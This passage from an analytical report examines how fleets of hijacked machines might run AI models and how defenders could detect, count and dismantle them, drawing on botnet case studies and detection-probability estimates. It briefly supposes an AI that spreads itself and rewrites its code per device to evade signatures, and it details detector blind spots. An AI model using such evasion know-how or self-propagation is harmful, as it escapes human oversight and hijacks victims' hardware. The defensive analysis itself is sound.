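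Whether or not the design is real, it would make a botnet harder to detect. A botnet that used models already installed on its victims' machines would not have to move any weights, so defenders could not catch it by looking for that transfer. An alert asking the owner whether they had installed the model would also fail, because they had. The owner would have to notice the model running when no legitimate user had started it.

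The strongest report comes from Google, which says that hackers linked to China are running AI inside cloud systems they have broken into, using the victims' computing power (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). Running a model on a victim's server also avoids monitoring by a chatbot company, which has records of how people use its service and can ban those who misuse it, as OpenAI did with the accounts in Lyons's article.

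Google has a commercial interest too, since it sells cloud security. The report would be more convincing if a victim or another investigator confirmed it. But it describes real break-ins, unlike the work on laboratory worms, so the use of hijacked servers for AI is more than hypothetical. The report is not evidence of a fleet of home devices, or of an AI that spreads by itself.

### When the GPUs are supposed to be busy

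A graphics chip that works all night is a reason to examine an office PC, but it is normal on a server that a company bought for AI. A cryptocurrency miner on such a server still differs from the owner's AI work because it does a different kind of calculation and contacts a mining pool. An intruder's language model may use the same software as the owner's and put the same load on the chips, so the owner needs evidence about who is using the server and who pays for it.

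A victim can use its cloud bill to detect an intruder who rents new machines. If an A100 is half as fast as an H100, about 80 A100s would match the published estimate for two million TV boxes. At $3 to $4 an hour each, they would add $5,800 to $7,700 a day to the bill, or about $170,000 to $230,000 a month. A small company with a daily spending alert would find out the next day, while one that only reads its monthly invoice could find out weeks later. A company that already spends $100,000 a day on GPUs might mistake the 6% to 8% increase for ordinary growth. If the intruder uses chips that the company owns or has rented for the year, the bill for those chips doesn't change.

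In that case, the owner can compare the work the chips did with the jobs people say they ran. A cluster of 64 GPUs has 1,536 GPU-hours available each day. Suppose jobs with a known owner account for 1,200 of them, but hardware measurements show that the chips were busy for 1,350. The missing 150 hours equal about six GPUs running all day for an unknown user. The measurements have to be independent of the scheduling software, because that software can be wrong, as Ray's reading of 0% was. Many of the unexplained hours will turn out to be a colleague's experiment. But a company can check by asking the few dozen people who use its cluster, which would be impractical for an internet provider with a million subscribers.

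This comparison works only if the name on a job is reliable. When Ray is left open, as it was in the ShadowRay attacks, it accepts jobs from anyone, so the administrator can't tell from the job list who sent them. Requiring a login fixes that, but the intruders at the supercomputers had real users' logins. In that case, the administrator has to look for signs that someone else is using the account, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a sudden burst of jobs unrelated to the user's research. The surest check is to ask the user, preferably by telephone, because an intruder may also be reading the user's email.

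Outbound connections can help reveal a hijacked server even when its load and logins look normal. A training server usually needs to contact only a few places, such as the company's storage and some software sites, so its owner can block or flag everything else. Doing so would have caught the connections to mining pools in ShadowRay, though perhaps not the update checks, because many AI developers use GitLab and GitHub every day. The amount of traffic would be a poor guide, because at the earlier rate of 8,000 tokens a second, a server with four H100s would send less than 3 GB of text a day, which is little for a machine that regularly loads large datasets. The destinations could be more revealing. If the server were running a model for a fleet of weaker devices, it might exchange messages with thousands of home IP addresses. That would be normal for a company that offers a public chatbot,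 but very hard to explain on a cluster that only the company's own researchers use.

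## Counting botnets and dating their discovery

Detector test results can't show what share of the world's botnets has been found, because nobody has a complete list. The best substitute is the history of known botnets, including how large each one was and how long it ran before anyone noticed it.

Botnet sizes and discovery dates are less certain than news reports suggest. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the Sality botnet infected more than 11 million devices. But Europol's figures, as given in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), are more than 11 million internet addresses over the botnet's life and up to one million machines at its peak. Just over 15,000 machines remained when investigators cut them off from their operator on August 31, 2026, according to CrowdStrike's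 *Peer Pressure* (2026).

### Ways to count a fleet

In March 2012 researchers at the security company Dell SecureWorks set up a sinkhole for Kelihos, a botnet that infected Windows PCs. The sinkhole eventually received connections from more than 430,000 internet addresses, according to their account, which Sophos now publishes. Each infected machine has an identifying number, called a botnet ID. In the first few hours, the researchers recorded more botnet IDs than addresses, because several machines in a home or office can share one address.

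Taking over a command server's domain name has a similar effect, since every machine that looks up the name then contacts the investigators. XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, did this with one of Kimwolf's domains in December 2025 and estimated the botnet at 1.8 million devices, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The method misses machines that are using a different domain at the time, so it may have undercounted Kimwolf. Unknown parties had taken down the botnet's domains at least three times that month, and its operators had begun directing machines to their servers another way.

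A peer-to-peer botnet has no such domain to take over, but investigators can crawl it. Their computer joins the network, requests one infected machine's list of others, contacts those and repeats until no new machines appear. The crawler can't contact machines behind most home routers or company firewalls. CrowdStrike found that most of Sality's machines couldn't be reached this way, so investigators could count those machines only when the machines contacted a sinkhole.

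Investigators who know a command server's address can use backbone flow records to count a botnet's machines without joining it. The Delft researchers who studied cryptojacking had records from a large international operator that sampled one packet in 8,192. At that rate, an infected machine that exchanged 20 packets an hour with its command server would have about a 6% chance of appearing in the records on any one day and an 83% chance over 30 days. A longer period reveals more machines, but it also gives them more time to change addresses, so some appear more than once.

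Investigators can also count machines that search the internet for new victims by recording traffic to a network telescope, a block of unused addresses. Mirai's machines contacted addresses largely at random. A machine making 25 attempts a second would reach a telescope of 65,000 addresses about once every 44 minutes. A fleet that recruited machines another way, such as through preinstalled malware, might never contact the telescope.

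Investigators can estimate the size of a mining botnet from the payments it receives. Some mining pools publish each account's earnings, and dividing a day's earnings by what one hijacked PC is likely to make gives a rough number of PCs. An account that receives $500 a day would represent 10,000 PCs at 5 cents each, or 5,000 at 10 cents. Payments are less useful when the operator earns money by theft. CrowdStrike estimated that Sality's operator had stolen at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency by replacing the payment addresses that victims copied, but most infected PCs may never have been used for such a payment. An AI fleet might receive no payments, in which case this method wouldn't work.

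### Why the counts diverge

Most of these methods count internet addresses, and many providers regularly give their customers new ones. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) measured the resulting error using small devices that volunteers connect to their home networks for internet research. Each device has a permanent ID number, so the researchers knew the true count. Counting addresses gave a total 14% too high over one day, about twice the true count over a week and about five times over 28 days.

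They corrected for this by using the length of time that each provider's customers usually keep an address. If a machine keeps an address for *d* days and investigators observe it for *T* days, the formula is:

machines = addresses × *d* / (*d* + *T*)

If a machine gets a new address every day, it accounts for 29 addresses over 28 days of observation, because the observation usually starts and ends partway through the day an address is in use. An investigator who recorded 2,900 addresses would therefore estimate 100 machines. The published method averages the formula over the different lengths of time that a provider's customers keep their addresses. Over 28 days it found 91% of the volunteers' devices.

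Another approach is to take the largest number of addresses active at once. This avoids counting a machine twice but misses machines that are off or that investigators don't observe. When Böck and colleagues simulated observing only 30% of the devices in any hour, the best version of this method found 42% of all devices in a day, while the corrected address count found 95%.

They then applied all three methods to Hajime, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices. In the 36 provider networks for which they had enough data, they counted 33,496 addresses over 28 days in 2018. They estimated with the formula that these addresses belonged to 7,269 machines, of which at most about 3,500 were active at once. Those networks contained only 1.5% of Hajime's addresses, so the same ratios may not hold for the rest of the botnet.

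Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. The researchers found signs that about 9.5% of Hajime's addresses were each used by at least two infected machines at the same time. No general method can count machines hidden this way. Botnet IDs don't solve the problem, because a Hajime machine gets a new one whenever it restarts. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded more than 2.1 million Hajime IDs but fewer than 900,000 addresses in an eight-month crawl that ended in February 2023.

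Counting over short periods reduces the error from changing addresses. For this reason, *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch system for telling providers about infected customers, compared providers by their average number of infected addresses per day. But an earlier study of the Torpig botnet found that even daily address counts were 36.5% too high.

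| Botnet | Total over a long period | Number at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Hajime | 881,616 addresses in eight months | About 14,300 machines on an average day |
| Mozi, another botnet of household devices | 919,518 addresses in the same eight months | About 17,100 machines on an average day |
| Sality | More than 11 million addresses | Up to one million machines at its peak; just over 15,000 in August 2026 |
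| SocksEscort, a service that sold access to hijacked routers | 369,000 devices | About 8,000 in February 2026 |

Changing addresses could explain a large part of Sality's total. If every infected machine had received a new address each day for 23 years, about 1,300 machines would have produced 11 million addresses. The real botnet was certainly larger than that for much of its life, but the calculation shows that the 11 million figure is a poor measure of its size.

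The total also grows when new machines replace old ones. Suppose an operator captures 1,000 machines a day and keeps each for two weeks. The fleet has about 14,000 machines at any time, but in a year it uses more than 365,000 different ones. Turnover like this could have produced SocksEscort's two figures, even if every device had kept the same address.

For AI work, the number of machines online at the same time matters most, because a PC that has been cleaned no longer computes anything for the botnet. Most botnets are far smaller by that measure than their published totals, but a small fleet of powerful machines could still be useful. By the earlier estimate, a botnet of 16,000 gaming PCs, hardly larger than Sality was at the end, could match two million TV boxes.

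The same caution applies to the figure for Kimwolf. If the 1.8 million devices were addresses that contacted the captured domain in one day, and those addresses changed as often as they did for the volunteers' devices, the true number of devices would be about 1.6 million. It could be higher if some devices shared an address.

### Searches that found more than expected

Counting fleets is harder than counting the machines in one, because investigators first have to decide where to look. Early studies of browser mining mostly searched popular websites. One examined the million most popular sites and found 20 campaigns, the largest with 139 sites. Bijmans and colleagues combined three lists of popular sites with results from a search engine for website source code and found 204 campaigns, the largest with 987 sites.

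The count rose mainly because the search was wider. Of the 10,100 sites that were mining without permission, 9,175, or 91%, were on none of the three lists. One of the lists had only 27 sites that the other two lacked. Using several sources therefore adds little if they all cover the same part of the internet. Some of the increase may also be real growth, since the earlier crawl was done months before.

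Estimating how common mining is from a search of popular sites can produce the opposite error. Cryptojacking was almost six times as common on the best-known list of popular sites as on the internet as a whole, so applying that list's rate to every website would greatly overestimate the total. Counting only the miners on popular sites would leave out most of them.

Even the wider search missed the hijacked MikroTik routers. A report cited by Bijmans and colleagues put their number at 200,000 in August 2018. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Booij, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used flow records to show that criminals had controlled up to 1.4 million over ten months, or about 70% of all MikroTik routers. The larger figure covers a longer period and may count some routers more than once because their addresses changed. The earlier figure was therefore not necessarily too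 low by a factor of seven, but it covered only part of what became a much larger campaign.

Booij also compared flow records with threat feeds, the lists of malicious servers that security organisations publish. The feeds listed 1,105 servers in 2018. A machine-learning detector flagged 251,117 servers that behaved similarly, and Booij estimated that at least 188,000 of them were malicious, allowing for a quarter of the alarms being false. This estimate is much weaker than the router count because, if malicious servers were rarer on the real internet than in the detector's test data, far more than a quarter of the alarms could have been false. Booij examined gaps in known groups of servers by hand and found ten missing addresses, which would lengthen the feeds' list by about 1%.

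### Start, publication and disruption

News reports often fail to distinguish when a botnet began, when the public first heard of it and when somebody disrupted it. Black Lotus Labs published early reports on three of the botnets below, including the malware behind SocksEscort. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* names Raptor Train and KV among earlier targets of takedowns. Both relayed traffic for hackers linked to the Chinese state.

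| Fleet | Main use | Earliest known activity | First public report | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Installing other malware | 2003 | 2003 | August 2026 |
| SocksEscort | Selling relayed connections | May 2021, for its router malware | July 2023 | Early 2026 |
| Raptor Train | Relaying traffic for spies | May 2020 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| KV | Relaying traffic for spies | February 2022 | December 2023 | December 2023 |
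| Kimwolf | Relaying traffic and attacking websites | September 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| MikroTik campaign | Mining in visitors' browsers | Summer 2018 | August 2018 | No single operation; the mining service Coinhive closed in 2019 |

The dates in the third column are the latest possible starting points, because investigators can only date the oldest trace they find. XLab began investigating Kimwolf after receiving a sample on October 24, 2025, and that sample was already the malware's fourth version. SocksEscort had been selling access to other people's machines for years before the router malware appeared. The delays before discovery are therefore probably longer than those in the table.

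Publication may also come long after discovery. Black Lotus Labs began the investigation that led it to Raptor Train in mid-2023, more than a year before it published anything. Investigators may keep a discovery secret while they trace the rest of the botnet or prepare a takedown, which could explain why the reports on Raptor Train and KV came out at about the same time as the action against them. At least one company was already following Raptor Train for more than a year of the four years and four months before the public heard about it.

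For Sality, nearly all the delay came after discovery. It began as a virus that spread when people copied infected files, and only later became a peer-to-peer botnet (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Security companies had known about the malware since 2003, and Europol had supported work against the botnet since 2017. Yet victims usually didn't know their computers were part of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Whether Sality had been "noticed" therefore depends on whether the question is about virus researchers or the owners of infected PCs.

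The same distinction matters for individual servers. Booij found that machines had often been contacting a malicious server for several weeks before a threat feed listed it. Two thirds of the feeds updated their lists at least once a day, but frequent updates can't help until somebody has identified the server.

### Noisy and quiet botnets

The three botnets that mainly relayed traffic remained unknown to the public for about 22 months (KV), 26 months (SocksEscort) and 52 months (Raptor Train). Of the other three, Sality became known in less than a year and the other two within a few months. The difference makes sense because a relay uses little of the owner's connection and its traffic looks like an ordinary household's, while an attack has a victim who immediately starts looking for the source.

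Mirai is the clearest example of a noisy botnet. Researchers noticed it in August 2016 because its search for new victims caused a sharp rise in attempts to log in to household devices. The following month it attacked the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of traffic a second, one of the largest attacks recorded until then.

More than 96% of Kimwolf's commands were for relaying traffic, according to The Hacker News, but it also issued an estimated 1.7 billion attack commands between November 19 and 22, 2025. Around that time, one of its command domains briefly surpassed Google in a ranking of the most frequently looked-up domains. XLab already had its first sample by then, so the attacks can't have prompted XLab's investigation, but they made the botnet very hard for anyone else to overlook.

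Fleets used for computing don't fit this comparison as well. The MikroTik campaign became public quickly, but anyone using an infected router could inspect the script it inserted into web pages. Miners on servers have lasted longer. WatchDog went undetected for two years, and the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign may have run for fourteen months before Oligo found it. A fleet that ran AI models and attacked nobody would resemble those miners and the relay botnets more than Mirai. A delay of one to several years is a reasonable guess rather than a measured average, because the cases are few and were all chosen for being well documented.

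### Two weeks in a business network

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives a median of 14 days for discovering an intruder, which is very short compared with delays of years. But hardly any of the victims in Mandiant's cases were households. Most were organisations that had noticed something, or had heard about it from others, and could pay for an investigation.

Even if the figure applied to every machine in a botnet, it would not predict how long the botnet lasts. In the earlier example, the operator loses each machine when its owner discovers the infection after two weeks, but keeps a fleet of 14,000 for as long as recruitment continues. Each owner discovers only one infected computer, so the fleet could survive for years unless somebody connects their discoveries.

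### What the missing fleets would change

The six fleets in the table of dates have a median delay before publication of roughly 12 to 17 months, depending on when in 2003 Sality appeared and was first described. The median for all fleets is almost certainly longer, because the table can only include fleets that somebody found, and those that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing.

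Suppose ten fleets began five years ago. Defenders found two after one year, two after two years and one after three years, and the other five are still running undetected. The median delay among the five known fleets is two years. The median for all ten is halfway between the fifth shortest delay, three years, and the sixth, which is more than five years, so it must be over four years. If nobody ever finds the other five, the median for the known fleets will stay at two years.

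Adding more well-known botnets to the table would not correct this error. Researchers can partly correct for fleets that will be found later by looking at how many older fleets took a long time to find. That method does not cover fleets that are never found, so estimating their number requires other evidence.

### Estimating the unseen from overlap

One possible source is the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. For example, they catch, mark and release some fish, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

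Suppose a security company finds 40 fleets and a university finds 30, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 58. The university found 12 of the company's 40 fleets, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any other fleet, its 30 fleets should be 30% of the total as well. That gives an estimate of 100 fleets, of which 42 remain unknown. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of fleets on both:

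total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a fleet on the company's list is no more likely than any other to be on the university's. Real detectors rarely meet this condition, because noisy fleets are easier for everyone to find. If there are 50 noisy and 50 quiet fleets, a detector that finds 80% of the noisy ones and 20% of the quiet ones will list 40 noisy fleets and 10 quiet ones. If two such detectors work independently within each group, 32 noisy fleets and 2 quiet ones will appear on both lists.

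The formula then gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 fleets. The detectors have found 66 between them, which would leave about 8 undetected. In fact 34 are undetected, and 32 of those are quiet. The large overlap among noisy fleets makes both detectors look more thorough than they are. Companies that share information cause the same error, because a fleet that one of them discovers soon appears on the other's list.

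Dependence can also push the estimate too high. If one detector covers routers and the other covers PCs, their lists will overlap little even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. Booij found that, apart from two feeds, the threat feeds rarely listed the same servers. The formula would estimate an enormous number of undiscovered servers from such lists, but some of that number could reflect feeds that concentrate on different countries or kinds of malware.

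A useful comparison for fleets running AI would need two detectors that rely on different traces but cover the same machines. For example, an internet provider could search its flow records for chains of large uploads between homes, while a security company looked for unapproved models on PCs in those same homes. Comparing the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many such fleets both had missed. The estimate would still leave out any fleet that neither detector could find, such as one on TV boxes that received the model's weights before the provider began keeping records.

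## From one detected machine to a discovered fleet

A fleet of 10,000 machines gives defenders 10,000 chances to come across it, so they may be almost certain to flag at least one machine even if they are very unlikely to flag any given one. To discover the fleet, someone must still examine the flag and realise that it belongs to something new. The delays of one to several years in the known cases include both steps, and a short calculation can separate them.

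### The chance of at least one flag

Let *p* be the chance that defenders flag a given machine in a month, and *N* the number of machines. Each machine escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the machines' chances are independent, they all escape with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which gives:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *p* is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Defenders then flag five machines a month on average and have a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020) use the same formula in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* for the chance of detecting an animal disease in at least one of several infected herds.

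They also split the chance of detecting a single case into three factors: whether the surveillance covers the herd, whether anyone examines it in time, and whether the examination finds the disease. The assumed *p*, which nobody has measured for a fleet running AI, can be split in a similar way. If 4,000 of the 10,000 machines run security software, as in the earlier example, the software has to flag one protected machine in 800 each month to produce the assumed *p*. That rate is far below the example's 95% because the 95% was for programs the software could already recognize.

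### The chance that somebody recognises it

Let *r* be the chance that somebody examines a flag and recognises the program as something new. The monthly chance of discovery is then:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)^*N*

If we also assume that *r* is 1%, the five flags a month lead to an average of 0.05 recognitions a month. The monthly chance of discovery is then about 5%, and the median wait is about 14 months. The fleet has a one-in-six chance of still being undiscovered after three years. Flags alone would do the operator little harm, because even if every owner cleaned a flagged machine immediately, the fleet would lose about 70 of its 10,000 machines in 14 months.

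Surveys suggest that many flags are never examined. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% of alerts went unaddressed in a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the security company Vectra AI. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 28% went uninvestigated in a survey of 250 professionals by another vendor, Prophet Security. Both companies sell tools for handling alerts and benefit from high figures. If these figures are accurate, companies examine between 37% and 72% of their alerts. For *r* to be 1%, somebody would then have to recognise the fleet in one of every 37 to 72 alerts examined.

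The examination is often brief. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security center where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain after automatic filtering, and an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would occupy more than nine people for a full working day. Over half of the alerts had never occurred before, so an alert about an AI program wouldn't stand out just because it was unfamiliar.

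At home there is usually no analyst, but the antivirus company may receive a copy of the suspicious file. One such company, Doctor Web, says it receives up to a million samples a day and processes 93% to 95% of them automatically. On a day with a million samples, that would leave 50,000 to 70,000 for its analysts. They can't study them all closely, because a full analysis of one sample may take hours or even days (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025, *ClarAVy*). *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, by Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, says that human experts examine only a tiny fraction of what a security company collects.

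The automatic system may well block a program without anyone learning what it does. Joyce and Everett's group notes that antivirus products use placeholder names, such as McAfee's "Artemis", when they can't identify a more specific malware family. A person can also examine a case and reach the wrong conclusion. Cameron and colleagues recall that doctors first classified the early cases of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, as influenza. None of these sources measures how often an analyst would recognise AI work, so 1% remains a guess.

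### Which of the three matters most

The table changes one value at a time by a factor of ten. All values of *N*, *p* and *r* are assumed.

| Change | *N* | *p* | *r* | Chance of at least one flag in a month | Chance of discovery in a month | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1% | 99.3% | 4.9% | 14 months |
| Fewer machines | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1% | 39% | 0.5% | 11.5 years |
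| More machines | 100,000 | 0.0005 | 1% | Almost 100% | 39% | 6 weeks |
| Weaker detectors | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1% | 39% | 0.5% | 11.5 years |
| Better detectors | 10,000 | 0.005 | 1% | Almost 100% | 39% | 6 weeks |
| Worse recognition | 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 0.5% | 11.5 years |
| Better recognition | 10,000 | 0.0005 | 10% | 99.3% | 39% | 6 weeks |

The wait depends almost entirely on the product of *N*, *p* and *r*, so doubling any one of them has about the same effect. Defenders don't choose *N*. They could raise *p* from 0.0005 to the 38% of machines in the earlier example, but usually only after somebody has recognised the program and written a signature for it. Until then, *r* is the easiest value to improve, because the flags already exist. If analysts recognised the fleet in half of its flags, the median wait would fall to about eight days without any new detectors.

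### When every machine has the same blind spot

The calculation so far assumes that each machine has an independent chance of being detected. Studies of animal disease make similar simplifications. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, it is usually wrong to assume that every individual is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested.

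Unequal chances of detection do not by themselves change the result much. If defenders can never flag 8,000 of the machines but have a monthly chance of 0.0025 of flagging each of the other 2,000, they still expect five flags a month, and the chance of at least one is still 99.3%.

A shared blind spot is much more serious. Suppose all 10,000 machines are the same type of device and run the same program. There is a 10% chance that detectors can recognise this combination, in which case *p* is 0.005. Otherwise *p* is zero. Averaged over both possibilities, defenders still expect five flags a month, but the chance of at least one flag is now 10%. If the detectors can't recognise the combination, waiting longer won't help unless somebody introduces a different detector.

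If the fleet has five types of device, with 2,000 machines of each, and the detectors' blind spots are independent across types, the chance that detectors can recognise at least one type is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The table compares the three cases, again assuming *r* is 1%.

| Fleet of 10,000 machines | Average flags a month | Chance of at least one flag in a month | Chance of discovery within a year |
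|---|---|---|---|
| Independent machines | 5 | 99.3% | 45% |
| One type, one shared blind spot | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Five types, separate blind spots | 5 | 41% | 30% |

A mixed fleet is therefore easier to discover than a uniform one of the same size, as long as somebody monitors the additional types of device. Adding cameras and TV boxes that run no security software gives their defenders no evidence of the hijacking.

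Security products can share blind spots too. *MalDICT* (2023), which introduced a collection of labelled malware for research, found that 11 antivirus products used the BitDefender engine to some degree, often along with their own technology. If each of the 11 had a 50% chance of missing a new program, all of them would miss it about once in 2,000 cases if their misses were independent, but half the time if they relied entirely on the same engine. The real figure must lie between the two.

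Licensing explains only part of the overlap. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) examined 25 million VirusTotal reports and found that direct links, such as one company copying another's results, accounted for less of the agreement than experts had thought. The relationships also changed a good deal over the years. Choosing a company with a different owner doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion on a file.

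### When one signature exposes every copy

The same uniformity helps defenders once they have recognised a single copy. In March 2018 a criminal group used malware called Dofoil to try to install cryptocurrency miners on many Windows PCs. Microsoft's antivirus software detected the malware's unusual method of restarting itself and sent a report to the company's servers. Microsoft (2018) says that automatic classifiers there began blocking the malware within milliseconds. The software blocked more than 80,000 instances at first and recorded more than 400,000 in the following 12 hours. Staff assigned the correct family name only later, so most of the early protection did not depend on anyone identifying the malware.

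Microsoft's figures count instances, not PCs. The attack was unusually easy to notice because tens of thousands of attempts arrived together, but the preparation for it was much less visible. In a follow-up, Microsoft traced the outbreak to MediaGet, a file-sharing program whose update the attackers had tampered with in mid-February, about three weeks earlier. Microsoft used a new update method to send protection directly to PCs within 15 minutes of identifying the outbreak.

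In the fleet of 10,000, a signature that recognised 95% of copies could raise the number of flagged machines from five a month to 3,800 almost at once. This assumes that one signature fits every copy. Dexphot, another malware campaign, kept changing its files, and Microsoft relied partly on monitoring behaviour to catch copies that got past its other checks. An AI that rewrote its own programs for each device would cause the same problem.

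The weights might be easier to match because every copy of a model needs them, although compressing them differently would change the file. A privately modified model would make a much better signature than a popular public one, since few others would have it.

### StripedFly

StripedFly, spying malware that analysts long dismissed as a miner, shows that defenders can flag something without recognising it. According to *StripedFly*, on the security company Kaspersky's research site Securelist, Kaspersky's systems first detected the malware on August 24, 2017. It mined Monero, but it could also steal passwords and documents, take screenshots and record through the microphone. Zero Day's *Sophisticated StripedFly Spy Platform Masqueraded for Years as Crypto Miner* reports that the miner earned about $10 in 2017 and $500 in 2018, so it looked like the work of criminals who were making little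 money.

In 2022 Kaspersky's software made two unexpected detections inside a Windows system process. The code resembled tools of the Equation Group, a hacking group associated with the US National Security Agency, although Kaspersky found no direct evidence that the group was responsible. The new victims included government agencies and large companies, which miners don't usually infect. Kaspersky's analysts wondered why the malware encrypted its other text but left the text about mining readable. After investigating further, they connected the detections to the supposed miner of 2017.

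Kaspersky (2023) estimated that StripedFly had reached over a million victims, based on download counters in the public repository that hosted the malware. This figure is uncertain because, according to the Securelist account, the repository supplied about a million *updates*, and infected machines downloaded updates there only when they couldn't reach their command server. A separate counter recorded 160,000 new Windows infections between February and June 2022 and 60,000 between April and September 2023. Neither count measures how many machines were infected at one time.

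The formula fits this case poorly. If StripedFly had 160,000 machines throughout and *p* was 0.0005, defenders would have flagged 80 machines a month. With an *r* of 1%, the median wait for recognition would have been less than a month. At least 52 months actually passed between the first detection and the discovery in 2022, which is practically impossible under these assumptions. For the median to be 52 months, *r* would have to be about one in 6,000.

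The assumed *p* may be too high, since Securelist says that StripedFly avoided most security products by spreading quietly. Even if *p* were ten times lower, the chance of a 52-month wait would be less than 2%. The assumption of a fixed size could also be wrong, because nobody knows how large the fleet was in its early years. With only 10,000 machines and the original *p*, the chance of a wait that long would be about 7%.

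A more likely explanation is that once analysts had classified StripedFly as a miner, any later copy that matched the same signature would have arrived with that label, so repeated detections would have added little chance of correcting the mistake. This is an inference, because the accounts don't say how many detections Kaspersky made between the misclassification and the breakthrough. But it fits how the breakthrough came about, through a signature written for different malware and victims who didn't fit the old label.

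An early wrong label therefore does more damage than a low *r*. A larger fleet still gets discovered sooner when *r* is low, but its size hardly matters under a shared wrong label until somebody has a reason to look again.

### One sample that led to Kimwolf

*Kimwolf Exposed* describes how much XLab learned about the Kimwolf botnet from one sample that a partner sent in October 2025. XLab's analysts took the program apart and added its characteristics to their monitoring system, which captured eight more samples in November. One of the newer versions used the domain that the analysts later took over to estimate the botnet's size.

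XLab's count peaked on December 4, about six weeks after the first sample arrived. This was partly luck, because somebody else had just disabled several of Kimwolf's other domains, which drove more machines to the one XLab controlled.

The first flag might have come earlier. XLab later discovered that on October 7, someone in India had uploaded a closely related file to VirusTotal, 17 days before XLab received its own sample. In December, after XLab had recognized Kimwolf, it wrote that products on VirusTotal still detected very few of Kimwolf's files.

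One sample exposed so many machines because it contained the address of a command server. StripedFly also had a command server, but its address was in the Tor network, which hides a server's location. Investigators couldn't simply register that address for themselves. If a fleet had no central server, investigators would have even less to work with and would have to go from one machine to the next.

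*Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* suggests how much of a fleet investigators could find that way. The 2010 paper assumes that they can tell from each machine they examine which machine infected it and which ones it infected. If investigators examine one machine in 64 at random, they learn of 4.69% of the fleet, or about three machines for each one examined. If they examine the same number but choose the machines that infected the most others, they learn of 14.06%. In a fleet of 10,000, examining 156 machines would reveal about 470 if they were chosen at random and 1,400 if they were the ones that infected the most others. Investigators could continue from the machines they had found, but the paper's figures depend on records that an infected device might not keep.

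### What this means for a fleet running AI

The number of machines an AI fleet needs depends on their hardware, so the fleet's output is a poor guide to how soon someone would discover it. By the earlier estimates, the three fleets below could each produce about 80,000 tokens a second. All values of *p* and *r* are assumptions, chosen to reflect that TV boxes rarely run security software and that a server's administrator has the means and a reason to investigate.

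| Fleet | Machines | Assumed *p* | Assumed *r* | Average flags a month | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes | 2 million | 0.000001 | 1% | 2 | 35 months |
| Gaming PCs | 16,000 | 0.0005 | 1% | 8 | 9 months |
| GPU servers | 10 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.5 | 7 months |

The figure for servers depends almost entirely on how often administrators recognise flags. If they recognised only 1% of them, the median wait would be 11.5 years, because ten machines provide few other chances of discovery. One careful owner can be enough to expose a large fleet even if many others are careless, but a small fleet may not include a careful owner.

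The waits also assume a fleet of constant size, but one that spreads by itself might reach full size before anyone has had much time to notice it. If a fleet doubled every two days until it had 10,000 machines, it would have run for only about 950 machine-months by then. At the assumed *p*, the chance of at least one flag during the growth would be about 38%, and the chance of recognition about 0.5%. The real chances would probably be higher because spreading creates traffic that an established fleet doesn't. Cameron and colleagues describe the same problem with animal disease, where detection becomes much more likely as an outbreak spreads but may come too late for cheap control.

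Mixing device types would make it less likely that one blind spot covered the whole fleet, especially if some of the machines were company PCs overseen by security staff. Analysts could still label the program a miner, especially if the fleet also earned a little money by mining. StripedFly's analysts were right that it was a miner, but they stopped investigating too early.

Antivirus companies could raise *r* by checking whether the files they have already flagged contain software that runs a language model. This is easier than searching every PC for a model, because security products have no reason to flag most lawful AI programs. *The number of the year* reports that Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025. If one in 100,000 of those set off the check by mistake, analysts would have five false alarms a day to examine. That error rate is an assumption, which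 companies could test on their existing collections.

The check would miss some cases if it looked only for a model, because the sample a company receives may be a small program that downloads several gigabytes of weights later. It would also have to look for code that loads or fetches a model. The company would also need to rerun the check on old samples already labelled as miners, where a program like StripedFly would otherwise stay mislabelled.

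## From discovery to removal

Even after someone discovers a fleet of hijacked machines, its operator keeps the computing power until somebody cleans the machines, cuts them off or replaces them. The people who can do that are rarely the ones who discovered the fleet.

| Measure | Who can take it | What the operator loses | What stays on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing or blocking command servers | Police, hosting companies, backbone operators | Contact with all machines, until they find another server | The malware and the weakness that let it in |
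| Sinkholing | Security companies and police | Contact with every machine that the sinkhole captures | The malware and the weakness |
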